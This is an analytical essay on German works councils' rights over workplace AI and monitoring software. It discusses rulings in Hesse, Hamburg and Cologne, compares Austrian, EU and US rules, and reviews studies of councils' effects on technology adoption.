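Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* describes one such agreement, from a dispute in Hesse over a new personnel management system. A conciliation committee had set its terms.

Some clauses limited which of the software's functions the employer could use. If an agreement lists the permitted functions, the employer has to return to the council before turning on a new one, such as a score for how likely each employee is to resign. This helps to control later changes to the software, which most impact assessments do poorly.

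Other clauses set the conditions under which the employer could use log data to monitor performance and behaviour. Personnel software typically records who opened or changed a file and when. A works agreement can allow a manager to use those records to investigate a leak but forbid using them to rank clerks by speed.

The agreement also had a few provisions on data protection but no complete set of rules. The works council challenged the award over this and was particularly concerned about the processing of employees' data in the United States. It lost in the Fulda labour court and again in the Hesse Regional Labour Court, which held that a council can't force an employer to agree terms on data protection. The employees still had their rights under the GDPR, but they would have to rely on a regulator or a court to enforce them, probably after the launch.

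This division of labour is sensible in principle, since data protection law applies whether or not a council negotiates over it, but in practice it takes away much of the council's leverage. *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025), by the law firm GÖRG, observes that data protection is what employers and works councils usually argue about.

### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

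A medical technology manufacturer wanted its staff to try generative AI. It published guidelines on its intranet that included the line "Let's use generative AI as a new tool to support our work." Use was voluntary. Employees who wanted to try ChatGPT had to open private accounts in a web browser and pay any costs themselves (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The company couldn't see who had an account or what they did with it.

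In December 2023 the group works council demanded that the company block ChatGPT and similar programs until the two sides had an agreement on AI. The company refused, and the council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an interim injunction. On 16 January 2024 the court rejected each of the council's arguments:

- **Conduct at work.** The council has a say over how employees behave in the workplace, but the guidelines only told them how they could do their work.
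- **Monitoring.** The employer had not installed ChatGPT or provided accounts, and it had no access to the data. The browser did record which sites employees visited, but an existing works agreement already covered browsers.
- **Health.** The council had argued that AI could cause mental stress, but it had not identified a specific risk.

Schulke and Papke report in *Germany* that the court also reminded the employer of its duty to inform and consult the council about AI. But a breach of that duty would not have justified an injunction. When an AI tool doesn't monitor anyone, the council may therefore have little more than a right to be consulted, much like respondents to a public consultation.

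Schulke and Papke, who appear to have represented the employer, welcomed the decision as a relief for companies. They also warned that the court would have to judge company accounts differently and that other courts might disagree. The ruling follows from a law about surveillance by employers, but it creates an odd incentive. A company needs the council's consent if it pays for its employees' accounts and supervises them, but not if it leaves employees to find their own tools. The second arrangement is arguably worse for everybody, including the customers whose details end up in private accounts.

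Companies have other ways around a council. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), an interview study of German companies, finds that requiring a council's approval can help protect employees. But it also describes companies moving some personnel functions outside the jurisdiction of local works councils and of strict German and EU rules.

### When AI is part of a restructuring

A railway company planned to merge departments and introduce new software, including AI, and expected to dismiss or transfer staff as a result. The Cologne Regional Labour Court had to decide whether one conciliation committee could deal with both the restructuring and the AI systems. *Klare Grenzen für die Schlichtung bei KI- und Digitalisierungs-Umbau im Betrieb* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning from 31 August 2026 at length.

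A German works council has weaker rights over a restructuring than over monitoring. The employer must try to reach a compromise on whether and how to restructure, and a committee can mediate, but if the talks fail the employer may go ahead. The council can insist only on a social plan, which compensates people harmed by the restructuring.

The court accepted that the AI systems would probably need the council's consent at some point. It also held that the company had to disclose and discuss them during the talks, because they were part of the restructuring. But it refused to give the committee power to make binding decisions about the systems at this stage against either side's will. Otherwise, one side could use an award on the software to force through or block a restructuring on which the committee was only supposed to mediate. The court added that nobody could be certain which systems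 the company would introduce until the talks had succeeded or failed.

This order is unfortunate for employees, because their council can only argue while the company is deciding whether to replace them with software. The council gets binding rights later, when the main questions left are how the software will work and what it will record about the remaining employees. It can still delay the launch then, which should give the company some reason to listen earlier.

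### Weaker rights and one stronger one

| Law | What the employer must do | If employees' representatives object |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, AI that doesn't monitor staff | Inform and consult | Employer can usually go ahead |
| Germany, software that could monitor staff | Reach agreement | Conciliation committee decides |
| Austria, controls that affect human dignity | Reach agreement | System stays off |
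| EU AI Act, high-risk AI at work | Inform | Employer can go ahead |
| United States, unionised workplaces | Bargain, unless the contract waives it | Employer can usually impose its terms after deadlock |

Austria comes closest to giving works councils a real veto. Eurofound's *Austria* (2023) explains that an employer needs the works council's consent for control systems that affect human dignity, and that using one without an agreement is illegal. No conciliation body can override a refusal. Deciding which systems affect dignity is difficult, and employers have an interest in a narrow definition.

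The EU AI Act is much weaker. Under Article 26(7), employers must inform workers' representatives and the workers concerned before using a high-risk system in the workplace. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) lists court enforcement and administrative fines as possible consequences of not doing so. But an employer could comply by sending an email the day before the launch. Like fundamental rights assessments, the duty has been delayed to December 2027. It adds little in Germany, where the Act leaves works councils' existing, stronger rights in place. It could matter more in countries where employers now tell employees nothing.

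American employees depend on a union to give them a say, and only about 6% of private-sector workers have one. An employer must bargain with the union over changes to working conditions, and the National Labor Relations Board decided in 1997 that this included hidden cameras. However, many union contracts contain a management-rights clause that lets the employer introduce new equipment without further bargaining.

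Some American unions have bargained for protections concerning new technology. The Culinary Union's 2018 contracts with Las Vegas casino companies required up to 180 days' notice of technology that could affect jobs. After a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America won a 2023 contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material they give them. German works councils can't call strikes, so a strong American union can apply more pressure that way. Most American workers have neither a works council nor a strong union. TechEquity's *Take the mic worker voice* (2025) lists suppression of the right to organise among the harms of workplace technology, so monitoring may also make it harder to form a union that could object to it.

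### What studies of works councils measure

*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* compared German workplaces with and without councils, using a 2016 survey combined with official employment records. Workplaces with councils had less digital technology on average, as would be expected if councils mostly obstructed it. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils seemed to encourage the technology, perhaps because it made the work easier.

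*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023), a study of more than 21,000 European workplaces, found that those with formal employee representation used more digital monitoring than those without.

Neither comparison proves that the representatives caused the difference. Workplaces with councils tend to be larger, older and better paid, and large employers have more reason to monitor people they rarely meet. Employees may also set up a council because management has started to watch them. Adjusting for size and industry can't account for everything that leads employees to organise.

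Belloc and colleagues therefore compared firms just above and just below the size at which many European countries grant employees representation rights. If the threshold is 50, a firm with 51 employees is probably much like one with 49, except that its staff have the right to representation. A difference in monitoring between the two groups is then more likely to come from representation. The positive effect remained. The method is an improvement, but its results apply mainly to firms near the threshold, and other regulations sometimes start at the same size.

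Their explanation is that representatives negotiate safeguards that make monitoring less useful for disciplining employees and make employees less hostile to it. Employers can then introduce monitoring more easily. The result also fits a less encouraging explanation, in which councils approve monitoring that employees would otherwise have resisted. To choose between the two, researchers would need to compare the systems employers first proposed with the ones they installed.

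There is better evidence that councils affect what happens to jobs. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) combined German employment records with data on industrial robots and found that when a plant brought in robots, existing workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs if it had a works council. The paper also notes that firms value their existing staff more when replacements are hard to find, which would leave less for a council to do. The study covers robots rather than monitoring software, and whether workers kept their jobs rather than whether they influenced a system's design.

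For AI itself, the evidence is mostly surveys. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* draws on 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. Three-quarters of managers and two-thirds of works councils saw productivity gains from AI, and only a minority of workplaces had turned those gains into job cuts. On surveillance, works councils reported changes in how visible each person's work and performance had become, while managers noticed hardly any. This is a good reason to ask both, since an employer who doesn't notice the change is unlikely to offer protection against it. The Oxford Internet Institute's research project *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes the influence of employees' voice on the use of AI as "largely unstudied".

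### Delay and cost

Employers complain mainly about delays. GÖRG reports that negotiations over software typically take months, and that courts interpret "suitable for monitoring" so broadly that even harmless programs can need an agreement. Ius Laboris reports concern that this puts German companies at a disadvantage internationally. The employer also pays for the conciliation committee, including its chair and any outside members, and for the council's expert.

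These burdens are real, and they fall hardest on smaller companies that want to try a tool for a few weeks. The broad reading of the law probably does waste effort on software that no manager would use to check on anyone. A framework agreement can reduce the problem. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, written for personnel executives, advises companies to involve councils early and to negotiate over categories of AI use instead of named products, because companies replace their tools so often. It also reports higher acceptance and smoother workflows where councils help introduce AI. Since this comes from the employers' side, it is fairly persuasive evidence that negotiation has some benefits for companies. Broad categories are riskier for employees, because they could let in a product that employees would have refused.

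The union IG Metall is also an employer. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, it let its roughly 2,500 staff experiment with AI together in a protected setting before it settled binding rules. The rules are meant to encourage some uses and rule out others entirely. A union is not a typical employer, but because the trials came first, people were negotiating about tools they had used.

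German employers and unions still disagree about works councils' powers. In September 2026, employers called for faster procedures and, in some cases, limits on works councils' involvement, to give themselves more freedom in crises and restructurings (dpa-AFX, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). The union IG Metall objected (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026). In December, the national employers' and union federations agreed a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, the German term for these shared decisions (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

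### What claimants and migrants lack

A German welfare office might buy software to score claims for fraud. If the software records which caseworkers override its scores, the office will normally have to involve its staff council, because the software could be used to monitor the caseworkers. The claimants whose income depends on the scores have no comparable right to be involved.

Part of the explanation is that employees have a permanent body. A works council exists before anyone proposes a system, its members learn from earlier negotiations, and the law forbids the employer to penalise them for their council work. Visa applicants may live in dozens of countries and deal with the immigration department only once. Welfare claimants are easier to organise, but Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council, which could give advice but not withhold consent.

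Even some employees can't form a works council. In a January 2026 case about couriers whose employers manage them through an app, the Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area without organisational independence can't have its own works council, according to Buse's *BAG on platform work*. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* reports that the Cologne court had already held that instructions from an app don't amount to local management. The couriers' work depends on software more than most people's, and the software is part of the reason they have no local manager for a council to negotiate with.

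Employees also have leverage because their employer needs their cooperation on other matters. A German company must get its council's consent for overtime and shift changes as well as for software, so if a manager tricks the council over a monitoring tool, the council may refuse overtime when a large order comes in. Both sides also want the company to survive, which gives them a reason to compromise. A welfare office doesn't depend on its claimants in this way. An immigration department may lose nothing by annoying applicants, and some of the politicians in charge of it may want fewer people to apply.

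Legal backing is the easiest of these conditions to copy. A legislature could give a claimants' council a paid expert, a right to see plans early and access to a committee with an independent chair, none of which requires claimants to have economic power. Making the committee's award binding on a public agency would be harder. In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that when a decision significantly affects how officials carry out their public duties, someone answerable to voters must have the last word, even against a staff council. That objection would be stronger against a council of claimants, who are a small part of the public that pays for benefits. An award could instead suspend the system's launch until elected representatives had overruled the award in a public vote.
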